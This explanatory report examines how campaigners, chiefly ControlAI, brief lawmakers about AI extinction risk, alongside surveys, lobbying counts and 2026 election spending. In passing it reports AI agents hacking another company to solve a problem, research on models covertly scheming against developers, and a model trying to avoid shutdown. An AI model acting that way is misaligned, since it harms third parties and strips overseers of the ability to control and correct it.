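# Telling politicians and the public about AI risk: what briefings and explainer media have achieved

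## Who is trying to inform politicians and the public about AI risk, and how did it begin?

Since 2023, campaign groups, research institutes, heads of AI companies, people who have left those companies and independent video makers have tried to convince legislators and the public that advanced AI could endanger all of humanity. Some brief members of parliament in private. Others publish books, films and videos, stage protests or testify before official bodies. Most of the organised work dates from late 2024 or after, though the warnings are far older.

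### The claim, and the dispute over it

Three terms recur. "Superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work, although campaign texts and bills set different thresholds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "loss of control" as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. "Extinction risk" is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans.

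They share a fairly short argument. An AI system given a goal may pick dangerous or illegal means of reaching it. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the example of about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem. The possible damage grows as people delegate more decisions to such systems. A system that could outthink its overseers might also be able to stop them from correcting it. Extinction would not necessarily follow, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for futures in which people survive but permanently lose any say in what happens.

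Experts disagree widely about the odds of an AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects published estimates, including 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's systems; more than 95 per cent from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for some two decades; and 99.9 per cent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the estimate of Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, below 0.01 per cent. The estimates are hard to compare because many of the people quoted give no time frame, and some use "doom" to mean extinction while others mean permanent loss of power.

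Surveys draw on more people but have their own problems. In December 2024, the AI Impacts project asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about a tenth of those who received the invitation replied, and the sample probably included too few researchers from the leading companies. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scholarly association, refused to take part in the previous round. He objected, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were framed from the perspective of people who fear extinction.

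Part of the disagreement over AI risk is about how fast AI will progress. In May and June 2026, a panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of all people within five years. The median expert's estimate was 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. Someone who expects slow progress can therefore accept much of the campaigners' reasoning and still think the alarm is overdone.

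Others would put different dangers first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to name their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 27 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power and disinformation. A five-year window favours harms that are already visible, so the result is weak evidence about the longer run. It does show that experts' priorities differ, so a campaigner who tells a legislator only that "experts are worried" leaves out which dangers worry them.

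### From scattered warnings to campaigns

Samuel Butler wrote about the rise of machines in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which the mathematician Alan Turing cited when he considered machines taking control. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a bestseller on the idea, *Superintelligence*. Even so, most people who worked on AI safety kept talking to each other, to executives and to the few policymakers they could reach directly. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* attributes this to a fear that publicity would start a race to build dangerous AI. The fear had some basis, since Bostrom's book helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

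OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made secrecy rather pointless. In March 2023 Elon Musk and many people in the field signed an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement, whose signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

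More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the first day (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of the three best-known AI laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It also lists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Other signatories it lists are Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and professors from Chinese universities. Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, also signed. Leaders from Meta, where LeCun then worked, did not.

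The sentence contains no probability, date or policy. That probably explains how rival executives and their critics could all sign it, and it also means that a politician can agree with it without supporting any particular law. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives a narrower aim, to open up discussion and create "common knowledge", so that people who privately took the risk seriously would learn that others did too and find it easier to speak.

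For later campaigners, the list of signatories was more useful than the statement's wording. Leticia García Martínez, who briefed British parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI, explains why in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Campaigners who open with "AI poses an extinction risk" must immediately prove it, and they lack the standing to do so. If they instead open with the statement and hand over the list of signatories, the discussion turns to why these particular people are afraid. Hinton and Hassabis have since won Nobel Prizes, which strengthened this opening.

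One objection is that company heads talk up the danger because it makes their products sound powerful. Newspapers raised this on the day of the warning. The Los Angeles Times, for example, asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. García Martínez answers that scientists without a company to promote have said the same, and that some employees gave up millions of dollars in shares to speak freely. This is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but it doesn't show whether the signatories are right.

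Politicians were already paying attention to AI by then, though not always to this message. Altman had testified before Congress earlier in May (DailyAI, 2023). At that hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. From September to December 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, convened nine "AI Insight Forums", where executives, researchers, union leaders and civil-society groups spoke to senators in closed sessions. One of the last dealt with "doomsday scenarios". The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024 rather than a bill.

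In late 2024, campaigners began approaching legislators one by one instead of waiting to be invited. ControlAI in the UK was among the first to do this. Others tried to reach a mass audience. In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Street protest grew more slowly. Transformer estimated that a march on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

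### Who the communicators are and what they want

Campaign groups make the most definite demands, though these differ. ControlAI's first British campaign invited parliamentarians to acknowledge the extinction risk and to call for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. PauseAI wants development to halt for a time. The organisers of the San Francisco march, Stop the AI Race, wanted company heads to commit to a pause on condition that everyone else pauses too. The most far-reaching demand is a ban on superintelligent AI, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported bills for one in both the United States and Britain. Humans First, an American advocacy group, takes a different approach. Alex McCoy, who runs its work with the left, argues that people already feel present troubles, such as those over jobs, and that this does not stop them from believing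 in the larger danger.

Research institutes mostly supply evidence for others to use. Bengio and colleagues wrote their report with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and it makes no policy recommendations. Research and campaigning sometimes overlap. The Center for AI Safety includes advocacy in its work, and Palisade Research, another non-profit, has published filmed interviews with people from the AI laboratories and says it broadly shares their alarm.

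Company heads have the largest platforms and the most obvious conflict of interest. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing and for a government power to block dangerous models (Miami Herald, *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*). On 23 September he and Altman addressed the UN Security Council, where Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). Amodei's proposals were more modest than a ban. He suggested narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with better methods of evaluating AI systems and common standards for testing them (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*, 2026).

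The British and American governments drew opposite conclusions. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said of the executives that "we cannot ignore them because they are right", and promised to make the control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, saw no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global governance. Industry leaders also disagreed. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked, told the Council that "fear-based narratives" lead to poor decisions and that he worried more about the concentration of AI in few hands. The Council had held an earlier session on AI in July 2023, where Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the world could not rely on a handful of companies to guarantee safety (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big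 tech can’t be trusted*).

Employees who leave AI companies can say things their former employers would rather they didn't. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the risks, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew worldwide attention. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews by Palisade in which Jeffrey Ladish explains that he left Anthropic because AI development needs real government oversight, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind stays because he thinks his work there reduces the danger. Palisade admits that the interviewees do not represent laboratory staff as a whole, because it found them through its own contacts and people with something to say were more willing to appear.

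The last group is independent creators, who make videos, podcasts and short clips for people with no technical training. They want viewers to understand the argument, and few of them draft policy. Some now get organised help, for example from The Frame, a training programme for people who make content about AI safety.

### From exposure to law

All these efforts depend on six successive steps, which the people behind them seldom spell out. People come across the message, understand it, believe it and care about it more than about competing issues. Some of them then act in public, and legislators pass a law. Each step requires a different kind of evidence, which something other than the campaign could also have produced.

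| Step | What would count as evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Views, minutes watched, meetings held | A news story sent people looking; a "view" may last seconds |
| Understanding | People can restate the argument in their own words | The audience already followed the subject |
| Belief | Answers change between one survey and the next | New incidents, or a differently worded question |
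| Salience | AI rises in people's own ranking of issues | Other issues faded from the news |
| Public action | Signatures, speeches, letters to legislators | Those who acted already agreed |
| Law | A binding rule passes and takes effect | Other lobbies, party leaders or a crisis |

Success at one step is poor evidence of success at the next. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53 per cent of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People can use chatbots and want strict laws without hypocrisy, but the majority who believed in the danger had not by then made it a leading issue in American politics. The Security Council session failed at a later step, because the US government heard the warning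 from the most prominent people available and declined to act on it.

The steps don't always come in this order. A legislator can sign a statement long before the public cares, and people who give private briefings are counting on this. The public can also demand a law out of fear, without following the argument.

Attribution, meaning the work of establishing what would not have happened without a given effort, is hard, especially when the outcome is legislative action. A researcher can show a film to half of a sample and compare their beliefs with those of the other half, but nobody can run that experiment on parliaments. The timing of events adds to the difficulty. For most of the previous two years, the people who predicted catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument, according to a Bloomberg analysis that Insider.gr published in Greek in September 2026. Then Hugging Face was attacked,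 other companies made similar disclosures and Coxon resigned, all within about two months. A campaigner who had spent the previous year meeting legislators could reasonably claim to have made them readier to act, while a sceptic could answer that the incidents would have been enough on their own. If a legislator acted only because a briefing had explained what the later incident meant, both were necessary, and there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

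## What happens in a briefing, and how do lawmakers respond?

Most legislators who accept a briefing on AI risk know little about AI beforehand. Within an hour, the campaigner has to explain enough about AI to discuss the possibility of human extinction, and then asks them to sign a public statement about it. In the UK, between a third and a half of the parliamentarians ControlAI briefed have agreed to sign.

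### What legislators knew beforehand

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The officials served counties, towns and townships, not state legislatures or Congress. CivicPulse, a non-profit that specialises in such surveys, drew the samples at random, so the results are better evidence than most of what campaigners have collected since.

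Slightly more than half of the officials did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI (the paper gives both 52 and 54 per cent). Support for government regulation of AI nevertheless rose from 56 per cent in 2022 to 74 per cent in 2023, and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent. Campaigners had not yet begun briefing legislators individually on any significant scale, so something else caused these changes. Hatz and colleagues think ChatGPT is the most likely cause, though they cannot rule out others.

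The officials were not necessarily any closer to accepting the campaigners' argument. The survey covered 17 possible effects of AI, including surveillance, misinformation and job losses, but not extinction. Someone who wants regulation because of surveillance may find talk of extinction as strange as someone who wants no regulation.

The British figure is rougher because it rests on one person's impression from conversation, not a test. In May 2025, García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she had met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Typically they had tried ChatGPT now and then, for instance to get help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, and both groups welcomed a setting in which they could ask "silly questions". She had at first sought out members with an interest in AI, so the rest of Parliament may have known even less. But members who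 already followed the subject closely had little reason to accept an introductory briefing, so her sample may have missed some of the best informed.

### From cold email to signature

*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* covers 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez gave, usually with a colleague, between September 2024 and February 2026. In 126 she spoke directly to a parliamentarian, and in the other 14 only to staff. Members of the House of Commons made up 42 per cent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 per cent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 per cent.

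ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. Finding members with a known interest in AI was slow, so García Martínez began cold-emailing others, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She follows up repeatedly because she thinks busy members answer whatever is at the top of their inbox when they have a free moment. She says nobody has been angry about this and some have thanked her, though an irritated member would probably have ignored her rather than complained. Before each meeting, she checks Hansard, the official record of debates, for what the member has said about AI. At the end, she asks which colleague she should see next.

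The meeting lasts about 45 minutes, which is generous. For Evidence Week 2026, where researchers meet parliamentarians, an Oxford team spent months preparing to explain in under five minutes how the UK could secure access to the most advanced AI (Wymes, 2026, *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament*). Five minutes may be enough for that kind of recommendation, but ControlAI's conclusion sounds outlandish to someone who hasn't heard the steps that lead to it.

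García Martínez keeps roughly 80 per cent of her pitch constant and uses the rest to try out new arguments. She prefers to test these on staffers, who ask more questions than their bosses and tell her frankly what they didn't follow. The order of the main points matters a lot, because each one removes an obstacle to the next.

She begins by appealing to authority, showing members the list of signatories to the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Members scan the page and sometimes remark that even Bill Gates is on it. She tells them that the list surprised her too and that she wondered what was driving the concern, which leads naturally into a discussion of the technology. She can also cite Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, who said in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". A Labour member will find it more awkward to dismiss a Labour minister than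 a campaign group.

Next she explains that AI is "grown, not built", a phrase she takes from *The Compendium*, a 2024 text by Connor Leahy and colleagues. Engineers write ordinary software line by line. To make a modern AI system, they feed large amounts of data to a neural network, a program loosely modelled on the brain, which picks up patterns from the data. Nobody specifies the resulting behaviour in advance, and looking inside the network reveals little about why it behaves as it does. García Martínez quotes a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of how these systems work.

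Briefers have to explain this before they discuss loss of control, because many parliamentarians assume that an engineer must have programmed whatever an AI system does. To someone who believes that, a system that resists being shut down sounds like a fault its maker could simply repair. The slogan leaves out how much developers steer a system through their choice of data and further training. But it is short enough for a member to repeat, which García Martínez considers very important. Members who support a campaign will have to explain why to constituents and colleagues, and they can't just say that nice people persuaded them.

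The comparison with other dangerous industries shifts the conversation from the problem to what a government might do about it. A bridge must be able to carry several times its expected load, a new drug must pass several phases of trials, and a regulator must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. The argument is that AI is also a high-risk industry, so its developers should have to demonstrate safety first too. García Martínez notes that a critic must either reject such standards in general or deny that AI is similar enough to these industries.

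Few people would reject the standards, so the argument depends on how similar AI is to a bridge. Engineers can calculate the load on a bridge, but no comparable test exists for whether a very capable AI system would stay under human control. A campaigner will take that as a reason not to build such a system yet. A sceptic can reply that a rule nobody knows how to satisfy amounts to a ban. García Martínez has a more practical worry, which is that members get interested in the bridge and the briefing runs out of time.

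The next part of the briefing is an example of worrying behaviour. García Martínez has used a 2024 paper in which Meinke and colleagues found that leading AI models could "scheme", or covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. She can also show a video of under two minutes by the research group Apollo Research, or an article from *The Times* whose headline was about ChatGPT trying to stop itself from being shut down. Such findings come from scenarios that researchers construct, so they are evidence of what a system can do, not what it usually does. A legislator who sees only the headline could easily miss this difference.

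Newspaper cuttings, which members often ask to keep, are also useful because they suggest that constituents are reading about the subject. She mentions a YouGov poll, carried out with ControlAI, for the same reason. In that poll, 79 per cent of the British public supported a national AI regulator, and 87 per cent wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.

### The statement

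The briefing ends with a request to sign a statement. ControlAI's British version opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then contrasts specialised AI, which helps science, growth and public services, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". It ends with a call for the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". According to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, a member signs by sending a short email, and ControlAI then displays the member's name and photograph.

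The opening sentence of the statement only asks signatories to report what experts have said about extinction, without having to claim that they have judged the matter themselves. The middle part is bolder, since it states flatly that superintelligence would be a threat, but it doesn't define the term. The word "promise" makes the final part easier for members of the governing party to support, because they are only asking their own ministers to keep their word.

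A signature therefore commits a member to much less than ControlAI wants. In answer to a reader's question in 2025, García Martínez listed the group's proposals, which included an independent regulator, a licence for anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and a power to prohibit superintelligence. By early 2026 she was arguing for such a prohibition in her later conversations with parliamentarians. Someone who signed to get a modest safety law might be surprised to be counted among people worried about superintelligence, though the statement does mention it.

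Staffers and MPs who saw a draft told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. García Martínez half believed them but kept the word because she thought it accurately reflected what the experts had said. Over 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, though we can't tell from this campaign whether a milder text would have attracted more signatures.

### What they say in reply

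Parliamentarians are polite to visitors, so a pleasant meeting means little. García Martínez judges a meeting by whether they later sign, introduce a colleague or offer to sponsor an event. During the meeting, she watches for someone writing something down. If a member just says "that won't happen", she asks questions until she finds the belief behind it.

One such belief was that company boards exist to stop unacceptable risks, and so would stop this one. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always work perfectly. Hardly anyone thinks they do, so the conversation can move on. But an imperfect board could still stop this risk, so a better answer would explain why the boards of AI companies in particular might fail, for instance because they expect a competitor to carry on if they stop.

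Others have not been impressed by the AI they have used. In May 2025 she reported that one staffer had told her ChatGPT was good only for mediocre chicken recipes. She responds to such doubts with real cases of alarming AI behaviour, and jokes that a robot doing a backflip gets the point across better than any polished pitch. Remarks like the staffer's have presumably become rarer since the attack on Hugging Face.

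Another common mistake is to think that a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. García Martínez replies that it only has to work out, correctly, that the strategy its developers intended is not the best way to reach its goal. A chess program can set a trap without wishing its opponent ill. She often tries to clear this up before giving the example of scheming, because a member who is wondering whether computers have feelings will not take in the rest.

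The defeatists accept the danger but doubt that anyone can do anything about it. One argument was that governments could hardly manage the risks of AI if they could not even get videos of suicides taken off the internet. García Martínez replies that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so the time to act is now. This is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't address whether governments are competent to act at all. She would do better to point to something they have managed, such as the aviation rules she has just described.

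Members also bring up company hype and China. She responds to the point about hype by citing independent scientists and former employees. On China, she thinks racing to build a technology nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable. That won't be enough for a member who wants to know what Britain should do if China races anyway.

García Martínez changed her method after a parliamentarian interrupted halfway through an explanation to ask, "what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian added that one could go home fully aware of the problem and still have no idea what to do. A single member can fix a bus route more easily than they can influence the future of AI. García Martínez now mentions possible next steps early in the meeting, though she still makes the formal request at the end.

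A lawmaker's party made less difference to a meeting than she had expected. She could better predict how it would go from whether the lawmaker had a background in computing, had worked on regulation before or had a child in the technology industry. Democrats and Republicans among the American local officials also had fairly similar expectations of AI's effects and disagreed mainly about policy. The subject may have been too new for the parties to have taken sides.

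### How many sign, and out of how many

By May 2025, about a third of the lawmakers ControlAI had met had signed. A year later, lgonza put the rate at 48.5 per cent in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. lgonza and a co-author disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They also disclose that much of their data came from ControlAI, so this is not an outside audit.

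The two rates have different denominators. One in three is a share of all the lawmakers ControlAI had met. For the 48.5 per cent, lgonza counts only politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting, which excludes anyone who signed by email without a meeting or in person before the meeting began. The second definition is more sensible, because a briefing cannot convert someone who has already signed. If anything, using it should lower the rate, so the change in definition doesn't explain the rise from one in three to 48.5 per cent.

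Time may be part of the explanation. A member who heard the case in April 2025 and signed that autumn counts as a refusal in the earlier figure and as a success in the later one. Signing had also become safer. García Martínez says the first few supporters were the hardest to win, and numbers then grew steadily, one briefing at a time. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began to introduce colleagues, and new members could see people they trusted on the list. This is how common knowledge is supposed to work. But AI was also increasingly in the news, and we can't tell from the figures how much of the growth came from the news coverage and how much from seeing others sign.

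The total number of signatories is a poor guide to how often briefings persuade lawmakers, because many probably signed for other reasons. There were 125 signatories in May 2026, and ControlAI says it has briefed over 150 parliamentarians. If none of those 150 had signed before their meeting, a rate of 48.5 per cent would yield only about 73 signatures, and roughly 50 people would have signed without being persuaded in a briefing. lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents alone, so most of the 50 presumably responded to ControlAI's own emails or followed a colleague.

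The most useful denominator would be the number of people invited, which García Martínez does not give. People who accept a meeting are not a random sample of Parliament. At first they were disproportionately members already interested in AI, and later ones often came through friends who had signed. Others had heard from worried constituents or tended to accept meetings in general. Nearly all of this makes them more likely to sign, so their signing rate does not show that half of Parliament would sign if ControlAI briefed everyone. Had the group chosen at random whom to invite first, it could have learned much more by comparing their signatures with those of members still waiting.

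The briefing also presents only one side of a dispute. The list that opens it contains no sceptics, and a member who signs on the basis of a 45-minute meeting with a campaigner has not heard the best opposing case. But several MPs and staffers told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI and that they were glad to hear about the risks for once. Prominent sceptics also reach Parliament. Yann LeCun, who puts the odds of catastrophe close to zero, spoke to a cross-party group of parliamentarians interested in AI on 26 January 2026, according to CMS's *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

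### In Washington

American campaigners mostly meet staff. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* describes 60 to 80 meetings in 2023. They began much as ControlAI's did, with a short mass email to staffers who worked on technology policy, and a surprising number replied. Most of the meetings were with legislative assistants and correspondents, who are fairly junior, and a few were with legislative directors. Staffers' influence varies because each member of Congress runs their office as they like, and in some offices even an intern can be the trusted expert on a subject.

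ControlAI's own American work has followed the same pattern. lgonza reports that in about nine months its staff briefed 18 members of Congress and staffers at more than 90 congressional offices. In Britain, nine in ten of García Martínez's briefings reached the parliamentarian directly. Even a convinced staffer cannot sign anything on the member's behalf and has to make the case again to someone else, so the British conversion rate is no guide to what the same number of meetings would achieve in Congress.

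Staff in Washington knew no more than their British counterparts. An advocate at the Center for AI Policy, who wrote *An Activist View of AI Governance* under the pen name Mass_Driver, met at least five congressional offices in December 2024 that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Two months later, a member of the House of Representatives did not know that people cannot readily interpret the inner workings of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In April 2025, the director of a district office asked for something explaining what a data centre is. García Martínez quotes these stories because they match her own experience. Mass_Driver told these stories to argue for more spending on advocacy, so they are probably among the more striking ones, but they fit what the local officials said about themselves.

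The Center for AI Policy, which has since closed, tried to meet for half an hour about once a quarter with the staffers who handled AI in most offices. It also held events with live demonstrations of AI risks. Demonstrations directly answer the complaint about chicken recipes, since staffers can see for themselves what a system does instead of taking a campaigner's word for it. But there is little evidence that they work. Someone who had collaborated with the group recalled that one staffer called a demonstration terrifying. It made an impression, but we don't know whether the staffer understood the risks better or did anything as a result.

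The group brought a full draft law to its meetings, which would require private audits and create a small government office with the power to block a dangerous system. Staffers often asked what other organisations thought of it, because few offices want to back a bill that has no chance of passing. The group says that when it raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, it usually got blank stares and the meeting soon ended. The statement that British parliamentarians signed doesn't ask for a ban, and García Martínez turned to prohibition only after many of them had come to know her, so their support doesn't show that they were more open to the idea.

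## Why is it hard to reach lawmakers and keep their attention?

Most legislators' offices have too few people to study AI. Companies talk to governments far more often than campaigners do, and in 2026 the AI industry also spent heavily on American elections. Campaigners disagree about how to use their small resources and how much to ask for.

### Offices with nobody to spare

A British MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and peers often have fewer or none. Most of the staff García Martínez met wanted to learn more about AI but said they lacked the time. Hardly anyone in these offices will read a long technical report, so a member may know only what they remember from one meeting about loss of control.

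In Congress, one staffer often covers many subjects. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025), by a former employee of that group, quotes Mass_Driver's estimate that the average staffer of this kind has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. This is a guess by someone who wanted more money for advocacy, and staffers in interested offices may spend hours a week on AI. But even if the true figure is double the estimate, a 45-minute briefing would take up most of that time.

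Offices that can't study a subject have to rely on outsiders. In December 2025, House Democrats announced a commission to develop expertise on AI "in partnership" with AI companies and others (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The companies know their own systems best, but they also have the most to lose from a strict law.

Keeping a lawmaker's attention takes more than one conversation. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the think tank CeSIA, describes a scale that starts with knowing that serious people are worried and ends with pushing for safety even when that requires some sacrifice. It counts 40 current members of Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches humans in every area, but places only about three at the top.

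One proposed remedy is repetition, preferably by several people who don't work together. The evidence offered is a canvassing study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, which is very little. Roughly half of the parliamentarians ControlAI briefs go on to sign its statement, so it seems too pessimistic to infer from the study that a half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff, who has twenty other priorities, would achieve almost nothing. But signing the statement takes one short email, and a member can send it and not think about AI again for months.

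Outside events can also undo a campaign's progress. In the summer of 2001, Congress was seriously considering a Patients' Bill of Rights, and President Bush was negotiating a guest-worker programme with Mexico. After the attacks of 11 September, politicians turned to national security and dropped both. Mass_Driver uses this example in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025) to show that a campaign can fail through bad luck and still have been worth funding.

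### Who else is talking to them

lgonza and a co-author, who both have ties to ControlAI, went through the meetings that British ministers disclosed between October 2024 and December 2025. They found at least 530 about AI with the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, held 314 of these, or roughly five a week. Industry voices there outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, while everyone outside industry had 28 between them. (314 against 28 would be about 11 to 1, so the authors presumably calculated the ratio on a slightly different basis.)

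These meetings are not directly comparable with ControlAI's briefings, because companies concentrate on ministers, while ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers and peers. MPs' own meetings are not public, so nobody can count how often companies saw the same backbenchers. Ministers are also supposed to meet the industries they oversee, and some of the meetings may have been about investment or data centres. Still, a backbencher who takes ControlAI's concerns to the department will be talking to ministers who hear from industry almost every working day.

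Brussels shows a similar imbalance. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying there, counted 97 meetings on AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The group is critical of corporate lobbying, but it has no stake in ControlAI's success.

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, by Mass_Driver's count, including 126 at Amazon and only 18 at OpenAI. Most would be employed even if nobody campaigned on AI safety, because the companies also lobby on copyright, electricity and privacy. But an AI safety bill takes months to pass through committees and both chambers, so at least one lobbyist is sure to notice it in time to respond.

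The November 2026 midterm elections brought in far more money, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light national rules to replace state AI laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want stricter rules. The amounts raised in the table come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), based on pre-election filings. The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

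| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who had said little about AI, so its higher success rate doesn't mean that its money worked better. The race for a New York congressional seat is more informative because the two networks backed opposing sides. One candidate, the state legislator Alex Bores, had sponsored a law that would require large AI companies to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents (Popular Information, *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, 2025). He lost the Democratic primary in June, even though Public First spent $15 million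 to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to oppose him.

The industry had expensive failures too. A Leading the Future committee and another closely linked to the group put $4.8 million into the Senate campaign of Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that she lost in a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. But Republicans did badly across the country, so her defeat doesn't show that AI money put voters off.

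For a campaigner, it matters more whether the spending frightened lawmakers who were never targets. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told Wired that she believes this was the intention, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (2026). Election results can't show whether it worked, because nobody records the bills that a nervous legislator decides not to support. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects lawmakers to fear voters more than the industry's money. The money didn't always buy agreement, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

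Opponents of regulation also have the easier job, because they need only 41 of the 100 senators to block a law. Their spokesman pointed out after the election that no AI law can pass the Senate without 60 votes. Campaigners for a law therefore need a broad coalition.

### Researchers and advocates

The campaigners are short of people, and Mass_Driver thinks this is partly their own fault. Using job titles on public websites and LinkedIn, Mass_Driver counted roughly 200 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates in American AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The count left out technical researchers, government employees and the ten people at the Center for AI Policy, which Mass_Driver ran. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. Some researchers also brief officials occasionally, but adjusting for that as well would not bring the two groups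 close to equal. The list of names is private, so others can't easily check how each person was classified.

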